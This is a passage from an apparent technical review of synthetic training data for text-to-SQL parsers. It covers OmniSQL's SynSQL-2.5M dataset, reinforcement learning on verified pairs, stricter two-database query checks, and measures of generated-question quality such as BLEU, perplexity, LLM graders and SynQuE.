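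The queries also differed. GAZP refilled templates from human queries, while the grammar of Wang and colleagues could build new structures. That difference would more easily explain a lack of benefit in GAZP than a loss of 3.3 points. Training one parser on the same pairs in both orders would settle the matter, but neither group published such a comparison.

GAZP's gains came from training on a mixture of generated and original pairs, so mixing does not always hurt. The generated pairs that helped were about the test databases, so the parser could learn something new from them.

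### OmniSQL: two and a half million pairs

Li and colleagues trained their parser, OmniSQL, on a much larger mixture, which combined SynSQL-2.5M with the training sets of Spider and BIRD. The two human-written sets have about 16,500 pairs between them, less than 1% of the total. Twelve open language models with 6.7 to 72 billion parameters generated SynSQL-2.5M, and the larger models produced most of it.

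Companies rarely publish their databases, but single tables are common on the web. The researchers started with 1.3 million of these tables and removed any that were not in English, had fewer than five rows or columns, or resembled another table. A language model then rejected tables with too little meaningful content, which left 19,935. For each one, a model made up a business that might keep such a table and designed a database of about ten linked tables for it. The first drafts were too simple, averaging 4.9 columns per table, so a second prompt asked for more columns and any missing links. This raised the average to 7.3. About five-sixths of the 19,935 attempts produced a usable database.

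The models wrote 300 queries for each database. When the prompt didn't specify a difficulty, the smaller models wrote queries that were too easy and the larger ones often wrote very hard ones, so each prompt specified one of four levels: simple, moderate, complex or highly complex. The prompt also supplied some stored values, a few SQL functions and the number of columns to return. That number was one for 60% of queries and two for 24%, because people usually ask for only one or two things. Software then removed queries that failed or ran for too long, and kept only one of any group that differed only in their values. About half of the original five million queries remained.

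Each question had one of nine styles: formal, colloquial, imperative, interrogative, descriptive, concise, vague, metaphorical or conversational. For vague and metaphorical questions, the model added a note explaining the wording. A change of style can easily change the meaning. In the paper's examples, the formal question asks for students "older than 18", while the metaphorical one asks for those who have "reached adulthood", which its note defines as 18 or over, so only the metaphorical question includes 18-year-olds.

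The models wrote eight candidates for each question. Another model turned each candidate into a vector $e_i$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system kept the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

This removes odd candidates but does not compare each question with its query. If most candidates contain the same mistake, the selected one probably does too.

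**Worked solutions.** Finally, a model wrote eight step-by-step solutions for each pair, each ending in a query. Software ran these queries, grouped the solutions by result and picked one from the largest group. Sometimes the chosen query differed from the original. Li and colleagues found that it often fitted the question better, for example because it left out an unnecessary column, so this step also repaired some pairs. Choosing by the most common result may be a weak check, because the models supplied only two example rows for each table and quite different queries can return the same result on so little data.

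The finished queries are more complex than human ones, with 1.75 joins each on average, compared with 0.94 in BIRD and 0.48 in Spider.

### How much OmniSQL gained at each size

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and tested them on nine datasets. The table shows average accuracy with a single answer and with a majority vote over eight answers.

| Parameters | One answer, before | One answer, after | Vote, before | Vote, after |
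|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 52.8 | 61.2 | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| 14 billion | 59.3 | 62.2 | 61.1 | 63.9 |
| 32 billion | 60.8 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 64.8 |

The smallest model gained the most, 8.4 points with one answer, compared with 2.9 and 2.4 for the larger ones. With voting, its gain fell to 4.7 points. The original model could already find many of the right queries, but not reliably on the first attempt.

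Model size may not fully explain the smaller gains. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights in the largest model because they lacked the hardware to train all of it. They also used a much lower learning rate for the middle model than for the smallest, so each update changed its weights less.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Five of the nine are versions of Spider, and two of these only reword its development questions. These are the one-answer scores for six of the datasets, before and after fine-tuning:

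| Test set | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (test) | 82.2 → 87.9 | 86.6 → 88.3 | 87.5 → 87.6 |
| BIRD (development) | 50.9 → 63.9 | 61.5 → 64.2 | 64.5 → 64.5 |
| ScienceBenchmark | 45.2 → 50.2 | 52.2 → 56.9 | 54.8 → 57.2 |
| EHRSQL | 24.3 → 34.9 | 31.6 → 39.9 | 36.4 → 42.4 |
| Spider 2.0-SQLite | 1.5 → 10.4 | 5.9 → 10.4 | 5.9 → 11.9 |
| Spider-DK | 67.5 → 76.1 | 73.6 → 72.9 | 78.3 → 76.1 |

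The largest model gained nothing on BIRD and almost nothing on Spider's test set. Li and colleagues suspect that some open models had already been trained on Spider and BIRD before fine-tuning. But the same model gained six points each on EHRSQL and Spider 2.0-SQLite, which has 135 difficult questions about business databases. For a model that already does well on the standard benchmarks, the main benefit of generated data seems to be on less familiar databases.

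The exception is Spider-DK, whose 535 questions require knowledge that they do not state. Both larger models did worse on it after fine-tuning, the middle model by about 4 questions and the largest by about 12, so chance may account for some of the losses. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the original models' better grasp of common knowledge, which came from their broad training. They suggest adding a question style that depends on such knowledge, but have not tested it.

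### How much came from the generated pairs?

None of these gains is due to generated pairs alone, because OmniSQL also trained on Spider and BIRD. Li and colleagues ran two more versions of the smallest model that help separate the effects.

| Training data | Average of nine | BIRD | EHRSQL | Spider 2.0-SQLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 52.8 | 50.9 | 24.3 | 1.5 |
| Spider and BIRD | 54.9 | 55.1 | 31.4 | 3.0 |
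| The same, with worked solutions | 58.5 | 59.6 | 26.0 | 5.9 |
| The same, plus SynSQL-2.5M | 61.2 | 63.9 | 34.9 | 10.4 |

The human pairs account for 2.1 points of the 8.4-point gain, the worked solutions for those pairs for 3.6, and SynSQL-2.5M for 2.7. A language model wrote the solutions, so most of the gain comes from machine-written material, but only about a third comes from generated pairs. These shares depend on the order in which the researchers added the data, and SynSQL-2.5M's share might well have been larger if they had added it first.

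Li and colleagues are less careful about this distinction when they compare OmniSQL with earlier methods. They credit synthetic data with a gain of 8.8 points on BIRD, but 4.5 of those points came from adding worked solutions to the human pairs.

The gain from SynSQL-2.5M also varied widely. It added 8.9 points on EHRSQL, where the worked solutions had lowered accuracy, but only 0.7 on ScienceBenchmark and nothing on two of the nine datasets. Accuracy on most datasets was still rising when the researchers had used all the training data, so more pairs might have helped.

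The researchers did not train a version on SynSQL-2.5M alone, but the experiment by Cai and colleagues gives some idea of how such a model would perform. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a sample of these pairs and no human-written ones, almost matched OmniSQL on EHRSQL but scored more than ten points lower on BIRD. Generated pairs alone can be enough to improve a parser on a new kind of database, but a high score on BIRD seems to require pairs that resemble BIRD's own.

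OmniSQL's results also weaken the case for a general rule against mixing human and generated pairs. Human pairs made up a far smaller part of its training data than of GAZP's, and the mixture still worked. Better-written questions, larger models and the worked solutions could each explain this, and no experiment has separated their effects.

### Generated pairs as practice problems

In reinforcement learning, the parser does not imitate the reference query. With GRPO, one of the most widely used methods, it makes several attempts at each question. Attempt $i$ earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 if its result matches that of the reference query, and 0 otherwise. The software then compares each reward with those of the other attempts:

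$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If 4 out of 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so $A_i$ is 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are right, or none is, every $R_i$ equals the mean and the parser learns nothing from the question. A large supply of easy generated pairs is therefore less useful here than in ordinary fine-tuning. A wrong reference query is especially harmful because it can give correct attempts a negative $A_i$.

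Arctic-R1-7B, a small parser from 2025, trained in this way on 28,000 problems, some written by people and some generated. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used human-written pairs instead. They had experts check each of 2,500 pairs from BIRD's training set, in up to four rounds, and found errors in 61% of them. Training on the corrected pairs raised the accuracy of Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, by 7.2 points on a corrected set of BIRD questions. Training on BIRD's original training set, which is almost four times as large, lowered it by 7.0 points.

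Zhu and colleagues conclude that careful checking is more important than generating data at scale. They criticise datasets such as SynSQL-2.5M because the questions follow a clear, consistent logic that real questions often lack. Their experiments support the value of correct reference queries. However, both training sets were human-written, and they did not train Kimi-K2.6 on generated pairs, so they have not tested whether well-checked generated pairs would do as well.

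### Do the strongest general models still need such data?

When OmniSQL came out in 2025, even its smallest version had a higher average score than GPT-4o (61.2% against 58.9%). General models have since improved a great deal. On Spider 2.0-SQLite, *SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) lists GPT-5.4 at 40.0% and the largest OmniSQL at 12.6%. A current general model can therefore beat OmniSQL on hard questions without extra fine-tuning on generated pairs. The general model's developer may already have trained it on generated SQL, but we can't tell from the scores.

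On BIRD, systems built for the task still outscore general models. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9% in June 2026, while Gemini-SQL2, which Google built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.04%. Google Cloud had earlier scored 76.13% on a separate BIRD track that tests a single trained model without elaborate preprocessing, retrieval or agent software.

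Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, an article about the Kimi-K2.6 parser that Zhu and colleagues trained on the company's software, gives more recent figures. It puts the top BIRD leaderboard score at 82% and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 in the mid-80s. These figures are probably not comparable, because the company tested the two general models on a corrected set of questions. Both models now have successors, which may do better.

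Scores on Spider 2.0 are lower. On its Lite version, Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite* lists Claude Sonnet 5 at 50.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 46.7%. Interfaze sells the model that ranks first, with 52.9%, so the table is weak evidence for the exact ranking, but it suggests that many of these questions were still difficult for recent general models.

Cost is one reason to train a specialised parser. With some changes to the reward, Zhu and colleagues' trained version of Kimi-K2.6 answered 91.4% of the corrected BIRD questions correctly at 3.5 cents each. A vote among 16 answers raised its accuracy to 93.0%, at 56 cents per question. Thinking Machines reports that the parser was more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 at 12–15% of their cost. The usual human score for comparison is 92.96%, which BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* attributes to data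 engineers and database students. However, they answered BIRD's original test questions, so the human and parser scores come from different tests.

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-235B, a smaller open model, on their corrected pairs. It scored 37.0% on Spider 2.0-SQLite, close to GPT-5.4's score, at a cost of less than one cent per question. These results are good evidence for specialised training of large models, but not for generated pairs in particular, since both models learned from human-written pairs.

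Generated pairs are still easiest to justify for a model like the smallest OmniSQL. An organisation can run a model of that size on its own hardware, so a hospital would not have to send patient records to an outside company. Models of that size can also improve the most. Expert-checked pairs for the hospital's own database would be expensive, whereas generated pairs require only the database and some computing time.

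### One database is not enough to test a query

Most of the scores in this section come from running each query on a single version of a database, where a wrong query can return the right result by chance. Habibollah and Rafiei measured how much this matters by having a language model create a second database for each question. Their system, SynSQL, is unrelated to SynSQL-2.5M. It selects the tables and columns that the question seems to need, then fills them with invented rows. A critic, also a language model, scores the result and can require up to three revisions. The system is not given the reference query, so it cannot tailor the data to it.

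A predicted query counts as correct only if it returns the same result as the reference query on both the original and the new database. The table shows six of the comparisons, in which GPT-4.1-mini generated the data.

| Parser | Benchmark | Original database | Both databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-SQL | BIRD | 72.1 | 65.8 |
| OmniSQL-32B | BIRD | 66.8 | 58.5 |
| C3 | Spider | 77.8 | 72.1 |
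| Graphix | Spider | 77.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Spider 2.0-SQLite | 40.0 | 29.6 |
| OmniSQL-32B | Spider 2.0-SQLite | 12.6 | 9.6 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 14 points across the ten parsers in the study. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell the most, to 25.9%, when Gemini-3-Flash generated the data. The parsers' ranking stayed the same on BIRD and Spider 2.0, but Graphix overtook C3 on Spider.

Adding a second test can only lower a score, so some drop was inevitable, and its exact size depends on the quality of the invented data. On BIRD, even the reference query returned nothing on 18% of the new databases. A wrong query can easily return nothing too, so the method misses some errors. It may also reject queries that would always work on the real data, for example if it invents two players with the same name in a database where names are unique. Still, Zhong, Yu and Klein found the same problem on Spider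 in 2020 with a different method, so there is little doubt that single-database scores are too high.

A stricter test matters more for small differences between parsers than for large ones. On BIRD, it lowered parsers' scores by 6.3 to 9.1 points. That spread of almost three points is about as much as SynSQL-2.5M added to OmniSQL's average, so a gain of that size could shrink or grow under a stricter test. The 13 points that the smallest OmniSQL gained on BIRD are much less likely to disappear.

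The same weakness affects reinforcement learning, where a query that matches by luck earns a reward. Zhu and colleagues checked the rewarded queries with VeriEQL, a program that searches for a small database on which two queries give different results. On average, it found such a database for 32.8% of them, and the share did not fall as training went on. One question was how much a customer spends on an average book order. The parser averaged the prices of individual books, which gave the right answer only because each of that customer's orders contained a single book. Zhu and colleagues reduce the reward from 1 to 0.8 when VeriEQL finds a difference, keeping most of it because VeriEQL does not support every kind of SQL and can be wrong. Together with penalties for ignoring the notes that accompany BIRD's questions, this raised accuracy by a further 2.8 to 3.8 points.

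## What makes a generated question good, and how is that measured?

Researchers often credit a parser's results to the quality of the generated questions, a term that covers four separate properties. A question should ask for exactly what its program computes (faithfulness) and read like something a person would say (naturalness). Its wording should differ from that of other questions in the dataset (diversity), and someone should have a reason to ask it (plausibility). Most measures capture only one or two of these properties.

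### Four ways to spoil a question

Take this query on the college database:

```sql
SELECT title FROM courses WHERE enrolled > 50
```

A good question for it is "Which courses have more than 50 students?" Each question in the table fails on one property.

| Fails on | Question | What a parser would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Which courses have 50 or more students? | To write `>` for "or more", which leaves out courses with exactly 50 students |
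| Naturalness | title of courses whose enrolled is greater than 50 | To expect column names in the question, although most users don't know them |
| Diversity | Which courses have more than 50 students? (when every similar question in the dataset has this wording) | To rely on the words "more than", with no practice at "over 50" or "bigger than 50" |
| Plausibility | Which courses have more students than the US has states? | A conversion from general knowledge to a number that almost no real request needs |

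Diversity is a property of a dataset, so it can't be judged from a single question. Implausible questions usually come from implausible programs. For example, the ice hockey query subtracted a player ID from a height ID, so no wording could have made it a plausible question.

The properties can also conflict. Sterbentz and colleagues give two questions for one complex query. The template's question is faithful but stiff, while the language model's is fluent but misstates the dates and filters and adds conditions that the query does not contain.

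### Comparing a question with a human one

Several older measures compare a generated question with a human question for the same program. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of the generated question's words and short word sequences also occur in the human one:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = B \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the generated question's $n$-word sequences that occur in the human question, $N$ is usually 4, and $B$ lowers the score of a generated question that is too short.

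Suppose the human question is "Which courses have more than 50 students?" and $N$ is 2, to keep the arithmetic short. The wrong question "Which courses have fewer than 50 students?" shares 6 of its 7 words and 4 of its 6 word pairs, so it scores $\sqrt{6/7 \times 4/6} \approx 0.76$. The correct question "What classes have over 50 people in them?" shares two words, "have" and "50", but no word pairs, so it scores 0. ROUGE, which *SQLBench* (2024) uses for questions written from SQL, has the same weakness because it counts how much of the human question's wording reappears in the generated one.

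BERTScore compares vectors instead of spellings. The language model BERT turns each word into a vector that depends on its context. If $u_i$ are the vectors for the human question and $v_j$ those for the generated one, half of the calculation is

$$R = \frac{1}{|u|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(u_i, v_j)$$

and the other half swaps the two questions. "Classes" now earns credit for its similarity to "courses". Unfortunately, "fewer" also earns credit for its similarity to "more", because the two words occur in much the same sentences. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of whether simplified legal sentences keep their meaning, BERTScore was higher than the human rating in 82% of cases, even though it tracked human ratings better than most other measures did.

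*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) compared such measures on a closely related task, turning facts from a knowledge graph into text. Measures that rely on a human reference had correlations of 0.62 to 0.92 with one another, but only 0.06 to 0.36 with a language model's judgement of faithfulness. The model was probably wrong in some cases too, but the gap is too large to treat overlap as a substitute for faithfulness.

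Overlap measures also require a human question for every program, so researchers can use them to test a question writer on existing human pairs but not to check the new pairs it produces.

### Perplexity and trained evaluators

Perplexity needs no human reference. It measures how badly a language model predicts each word of a question from the words before it:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

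where $T$ is the number of words or word fragments. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Low perplexity indicates ordinary, fluent wording, so the measure can identify "title of courses whose enrolled is greater than 50" as odd. It doesn't use the query, however, and "50 or more" is as fluent as "more than 50". Selecting for low perplexity also removes unusual wording, which reduces diversity.

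Trained evaluators use a model trained to grade text instead of a fixed formula. UniEval, from 2022, is given a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it is natural. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

Sterbentz and colleagues used UniEval to grade naturalness and understandability from the question alone. To approximate faithfulness, they had it compare each reworded question with the template question it came from. This comparison cannot detect when the template itself doesn't match its query. It also works only for questions that started as templates, so they could not compute the same scores for Spider, BIRD or other researchers' generated data.

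UniEval's naturalness scores are also puzzling, because it rated the human-written questions in Spider and BIRD below those in most of the generated datasets. Sterbentz and colleagues attribute this to the annotators putting coverage of SQL ahead of natural phrasing. That may be right, since the annotators were writing questions on assignment. But UniEval may also give high scores to polished text even when it doesn't resemble what users type.

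### Counting variety

The simplest measure of diversity is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. In *Beyond SELECT*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) applied it to SQL-Synth (a different dataset from SynSQL-2.5M), their set of about 114,000 training pairs, some generated program-first and others question-first. In a sample of 2,000 pairs, the ratio was 0.097. Without question-first generation, it fell to 0.072, and the number of clusters of similar texts fell from 1,586 to 1,159.

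When Wang, Song and colleagues kept only question-first generation, the extra variety came with queries that fitted their questions less well, as judged by GPT-4o. They blame the vagueness of questions written without a query.

The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so a low ratio near 0.1 may partly reflect the text's length. Two refinements correct for length. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) is the average ratio over a sliding window of fixed length. The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) is the average number of words it takes for the ratio to fall to a set threshold.

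Counting words can miss repeated sentence patterns. "Which courses have more than 50 students?" and "Which hotels have fewer than 20 rooms?" use mostly different words but the same sequence of parts of speech. Sterbentz and colleagues also count how many questions have a unique sequence of parts of speech or a unique grammatical structure. All these counts use only the questions, so shuffling a dataset to give each question the wrong query would not change its diversity scores.

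### How far can human ratings settle the matter?

Human rating is the most direct test of faithfulness, because a person who knows SQL can compare a question with its query. Rating is slow, so samples are small. In the hand check of GAZP's pairs, 51 of 60 (85%) were correct. With a sample of that size, the share of correct pairs in the whole dataset could easily be anywhere from 74% to 92%.

Raters also miss errors or disagree about what counts as one, so a quick human check can make a dataset look much cleaner than it is. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) reports 106 errors in BIRD, or 6.91% of the examples. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes a more intensive audit of a 500-question subset of BIRD, in which an AI agent could take up to 30 steps per example. Zhu and colleagues put the highest error rate from recent audits at 52%. Some of this difference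 arises because the higher figure also covers faults in the questions and their accompanying notes.

Plausibility is harder to rate than faithfulness. A database expert can tell whether a query is correct, but may have little idea what a nurse or a sales manager would want to know.

### Grades from a language model

Language models can grade thousands of pairs cheaply. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each pair as excellent, good, average or poor on several criteria, and Wang, Song and colleagues adopted the same scheme. For each criterion, the dataset's score is

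$$\text{Score} = \frac{1.0\,E + 0.75\,G + 0.5\,A + 0.25\,P}{E + G + A + P}$$

if GPT-4o rates $E$ examples excellent, $G$ good, $A$ average and $P$ poor. With 600 excellent, 250 good, 100 average and 50 poor examples, the score is

$$\frac{600 + 187.5 + 50 + 12.5}{1000} = 0.85$$

A dataset in which every example is poor still scores 0.25, so the scale doesn't start at 0. The average can also hide how many examples are poor. A dataset with 800 excellent and 200 poor examples also scores 0.85, although it has four times as many poor examples as the first dataset. If the criterion is whether the SQL is correct, a parser would probably learn much more from the first dataset.

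Wang, Song and colleagues drew 2,000 question-SQL pairs each from SQL-Synth and Spider and had GPT-4o grade them on ten criteria. Four criteria covered the question's relevance to real needs, grammar, consistency with the schema and clarity. Two covered the correctness and efficiency of the SQL, and the other four covered how well the query answered the question. The generated pairs generally scored higher than Spider's human-written pairs. The clear exception was the efficiency of the SQL, and Wang, Song and colleagues attribute this to the combinations of SQL features their method requires. They conclude that most of SQL-Synth is high-quality and suitable for training, but they report no human check of the grades.

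Li and colleagues had earlier obtained a similar result. SynSQL-2.5M scored 0.993 for grammar and 0.94 for clear phrasing, while BIRD scored 0.76 and 0.707. This result is partly plausible, because language models rarely make grammatical mistakes and audits confirm that BIRD contains many faulty questions.

The grades for correctness deserve less trust. When GPT-4o, the grader, answered SQL-Synth's test questions, its queries returned a different result from the reference query 15% of the time. In each of those cases, either GPT-4o was wrong, which casts doubt on its grades, or the reference query was wrong or the question ambiguous, which casts doubt on the pairs. *NL2SQL-BUGs* found that language models have limited ability to detect queries that do not match their questions.

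Comparisons with human graders give mixed results. *Synthetic SQL Column Descriptions and Their Impact on Text-to-SQL Performance* (2024) had GPT-4o and two people rate generated descriptions of database columns. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two raters agree and $p_e$ how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was between 0.12 and 0.25, not far above chance. In *BiomedSQL* (2025), by contrast, GPT-4o's grades for 100 answers to biomedical questions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with an expert's. GPT-4o's instructions there came from a rubric that a domain expert had already used, which may explain much of the better agreement.

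### Do models favour text written by models?

A language model may rate generated pairs higher because they resemble its own writing. This is hard to test because a model that rates its own answers higher may have written better ones.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases where the judging model's own answer was wrong or inferior and compared how strongly it favoured that answer with how strongly it favoured an equally bad answer from another model. If it favours both equally, the judge is bad at the task but not biased towards itself. When they repeated four earlier studies this way, only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%, but it favoured other models' wrong answers even more. Gemma-2-9B still preferred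 its own inferior answers by 22.9 percentage points on a test of general helpfulness.

Style may account for some of the remaining bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of a response influences self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed style as a factor by having ten models judge sets of story requirements chosen from a shared list. Self-preference disappeared when the judges were not told who had made each selection, but returned when a selection was labeled as their own, whether or not the label was correct.

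These studies mostly compare models with other models, whereas the SQL-Synth evaluation compares generated pairs with human-written ones. The studies make it plausible that GPT-4o favoured model-like style in that evaluation, but they don't measure whether it did. GPT-4o's verdict is reasonable evidence that SQL-Synth's questions are clear and grammatical. It is weak evidence that they are more faithful than Spider's, and even weaker evidence that users would ask them, because GPT-4o had no record of what users ask. Human graders could test for the bias, at least on a sample, if they didn't know the source of each pair.

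### SynQuE: ranking datasets without labels

The most useful measure for someone training a parser would predict which dataset produces the best parser. In *SynQuE*, Chen and Zhong (2025) tested whether this is possible with only a few real questions and no queries written for them. For example, a hospital might have eight generated datasets and 30 questions from its staff, and want to choose a dataset without training eight parsers.

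Four of the measures they tested start by turning each question into a vector:

- **Mean distance to medoid (MDM)** measures diversity. Software groups the generated questions into clusters and averages each question's distance from the most central question in its cluster. MDM does not use the real questions at all.
- **Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²)** measures how far the generated questions are from the real ones. With $n$ generated questions $s_i$, $m$ real questions $u_i$ and a similarity function $k$, it is

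$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i, s_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(u_i, u_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i, u_j)$$

- **Proxy-A-distance (PAD)** comes from training a classifier to tell generated questions from real ones. It equals $1 - 2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the classifier's error rate. If the classifier can only guess, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the distance is 0.
- **MAUVE**, an existing measure, penalises both generated questions that are unlike any real ones and real questions that are unlike any generated ones.

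Chen and Zhong's own measure, LENS, uses language models instead of vectors. DeepSeek-R1 compares samples of real and generated questions and lists up to ten similarities and ten differences. A second model then uses the list to give each question two ratings from 0 to 4, one for how likely it is to be real and one for how likely it is to be generated.

Because models tend to give some ratings more than others, LENS divides each rating by the average that real questions receive. Suppose a generated question gets 3 for "real" and 2 for "generated", while real questions average 3 and 1. The adjusted ratings are 1 and 2, so the question's score for being real is $1/(1+2)$, or about 0.33. LENS repeats this with the differences listed in the opposite direction and averages the two scores. It vets real questions similarly, scoring how easily they pass as generated. A higher average over both sets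 means that real and generated questions are harder to tell apart.

Chen and Zhong tested the measures on four tasks: judging the sentiment of financial tweets, text-to-SQL, classifying images and navigating websites. For text-to-SQL, they used three BIRD databases, about films, an app store and a computer science department. They generated eight datasets of 1,000 pairs for each database, using two language models and four kinds of prompt. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter parser on each dataset and compared the parser's accuracy with the measures' predictions. In the table, 1 means that a measure ranked the datasets in the right order, 0 means that its ranking was no use, and a negative number means that it tended to rank worse datasets higher. The last column is the average accuracy, in percent, of parsers trained on the three datasets that the measure ranked highest.

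| Measure | Sentiment | Text-to-SQL | Images | Web navigation | Text-to-SQL accuracy, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDM | 0.68 | 0.48 | −0.30 | −0.11 | 43.0 |
| MMD² | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | −0.02 | 42.9 |
| PAD | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 42.0 |
| MAUVE | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.09 | 43.8 |
| LENS | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 42.0 |

The average accuracy over all the text-to-SQL datasets was 37.8%, so every measure was 4 to 6 points better than choosing at random. The 8.1-point gain in the abstract is for the app store database alone, which has only 60 real questions.

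Perplexity was a much worse predictor of accuracy. Chen and Zhong fine-tuned a model on each generated dataset and measured its perplexity on the real questions. The correlation between perplexity and accuracy averaged −0.11, and its sign differed between databases.

The results for text-to-SQL are encouraging but uncertain. With eight datasets, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and few of the results for single databases do. The measures also need enough real questions. When the number rose from 25 to 50, MAUVE's correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.67 and PAD's from 0.16 to 0.59. These questions came from the same set that Chen and Zhong used to test the parsers, and for the app store, 50 questions are most of that set.

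Chen and Zhong recommend LENS for complex tasks and describe its correlations as consistently positive, but its correlation was −0.28 on one of the three groups of images. Its advantage on web navigation is small, and on text-to-SQL it did no better than measures that need much less computation. It was more stable than MDM on larger datasets. When Chen and Zhong merged the sentiment datasets in groups of four, LENS's correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.30, while MDM's went from 0.68 to −0.81.

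They also tried more than 7,700 weighted combinations of the five measures on the film database. The best combination had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.65 for the best single measure. But they picked it after seeing the parsers' accuracy, and with so many combinations and only eight datasets, some would score that well by luck. A fair test would apply the same weights to a new database.

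None of the five measures uses the SQL. They estimate how closely the generated questions resemble real ones, or how varied they are, but not whether each question matches its query. A dataset of realistic questions with wrong queries could therefore rank first.

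## Do better questions produce better parsers?

The cleanest test would be to train the same parser on two datasets that have the same databases, programs and number of pairs, and differ only in their questions. Researchers would need to repeat the training several times on each dataset, because two runs on identical data can differ by a point or so. Few studies come close. Most compare datasets whose programs also differ, so a gain credited to better questions may come from better SQL, more suitable databases or more pairs. One that does come close is the BART comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which a weaker question generator cut the gain on Spider from 3.1 points to 1.4.

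### A dataset that helped where two others failed

Zhao and colleagues first pretrained T5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on two kinds of generated data, one made by the method of Wang and colleagues and the other by the clause-by-clause method of Wu and colleagues. They then fine-tuned the model on Spider. Both kinds of data had helped an older parser, but they helped T5-3B little, if at all. Its exact set match was 70.3% with the data from Wang's method and 69.1% with the data from Wu's, compared with 70.0% without any generated data. With Zhao and colleagues' own new dataset, it reached 74.4%.

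The difference was much larger before the final round of training on human pairs. A smaller model, T5-Large, scored below 20% on Spider when trained on either of the older datasets alone, compared with about 60% when trained on human pairs.

Zhao and colleagues read through the older pairs and found three faults. Some queries made no sense, such as one that looked for overlap between students' names and ages on one side and teachers' addresses on the other. Others joined tables unnecessarily. Questions written for long queries often left out conditions, gave the wrong sort order or did not make clear what the query was counting.

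The typed templates that Zhao and colleagues took from human queries rule out many senseless queries, but types alone are not enough. This query finds teachers who have no courses:

```sql
SELECT teacher_id FROM teachers EXCEPT SELECT teacher_id FROM courses
```

Both columns are numbers that identify something, so a template that records only types could also produce this:

```sql
SELECT teacher_id FROM teachers EXCEPT SELECT course_id FROM courses
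```

The new query removes course numbers from a list of teacher numbers, which is meaningless. Zhao and colleagues therefore also recorded when one column in a human query refers to another, and required the same link in every new query.

When a query already has several columns, the distance weight that discourages needless joins takes all of them into account. For a candidate column $z$, it is a sum over the columns $c$ already chosen:

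$$w(z) = \sum_{c} \frac{1}{\gamma^{\delta_c(z)}}$$

where $\delta_c(z)$ is the number of joins between the two columns' tables and $\gamma$ is 5. Suppose the college database also had a `rooms` table linked only to `courses`, and the query already used one column from `teachers` and one from `courses`. Another column from either table would have a weight of $1 + 1/5 = 1.2$, and a column from `rooms` would have a weight of $1/5 + 1/25 = 0.24$. Zhao and colleagues chose 5 because it brought the average number of tables per query close to Spider's.

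### An easier text to translate

The last improvement concerns the questions directly. SQL contains details that no one would say aloud and leaves out things that a question has to mention. This query counts each teacher's courses:

```sql
SELECT teachers.name, COUNT(*)
FROM courses JOIN teachers ON courses.teacher_id = teachers.teacher_id
GROUP BY courses.teacher_id
```

The `JOIN` line is no use in a question, and `COUNT(*)` does not name what it counts. Before translating a query, Zhao and colleagues used fixed rules to rewrite it in an intermediate form, halfway between SQL and English:

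```text
SELECT name of teachers, Count ( record of courses )
GROUP BY ( teacher_id of courses )
```

A version of T5 then turned this into a question, such as "How many courses does each teacher have?" Another rule replaced the SQL for "sort by count and keep the first row" with the word "most". A table that appeared only in a join stayed in the text if it changed the meaning. For example, a query for students' names that joins a table of pets returns only students who have pets, so the question has to mention pets.

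This step made the questions only slightly more like human ones. On the queries in Spider's development set, BLEU rose from 27.7 to 29.3, and BERTScore barely changed. But BLEU is a poor measure of faithfulness, and the development queries were well-formed and written by people, which probably makes them easier to translate than generated ones.

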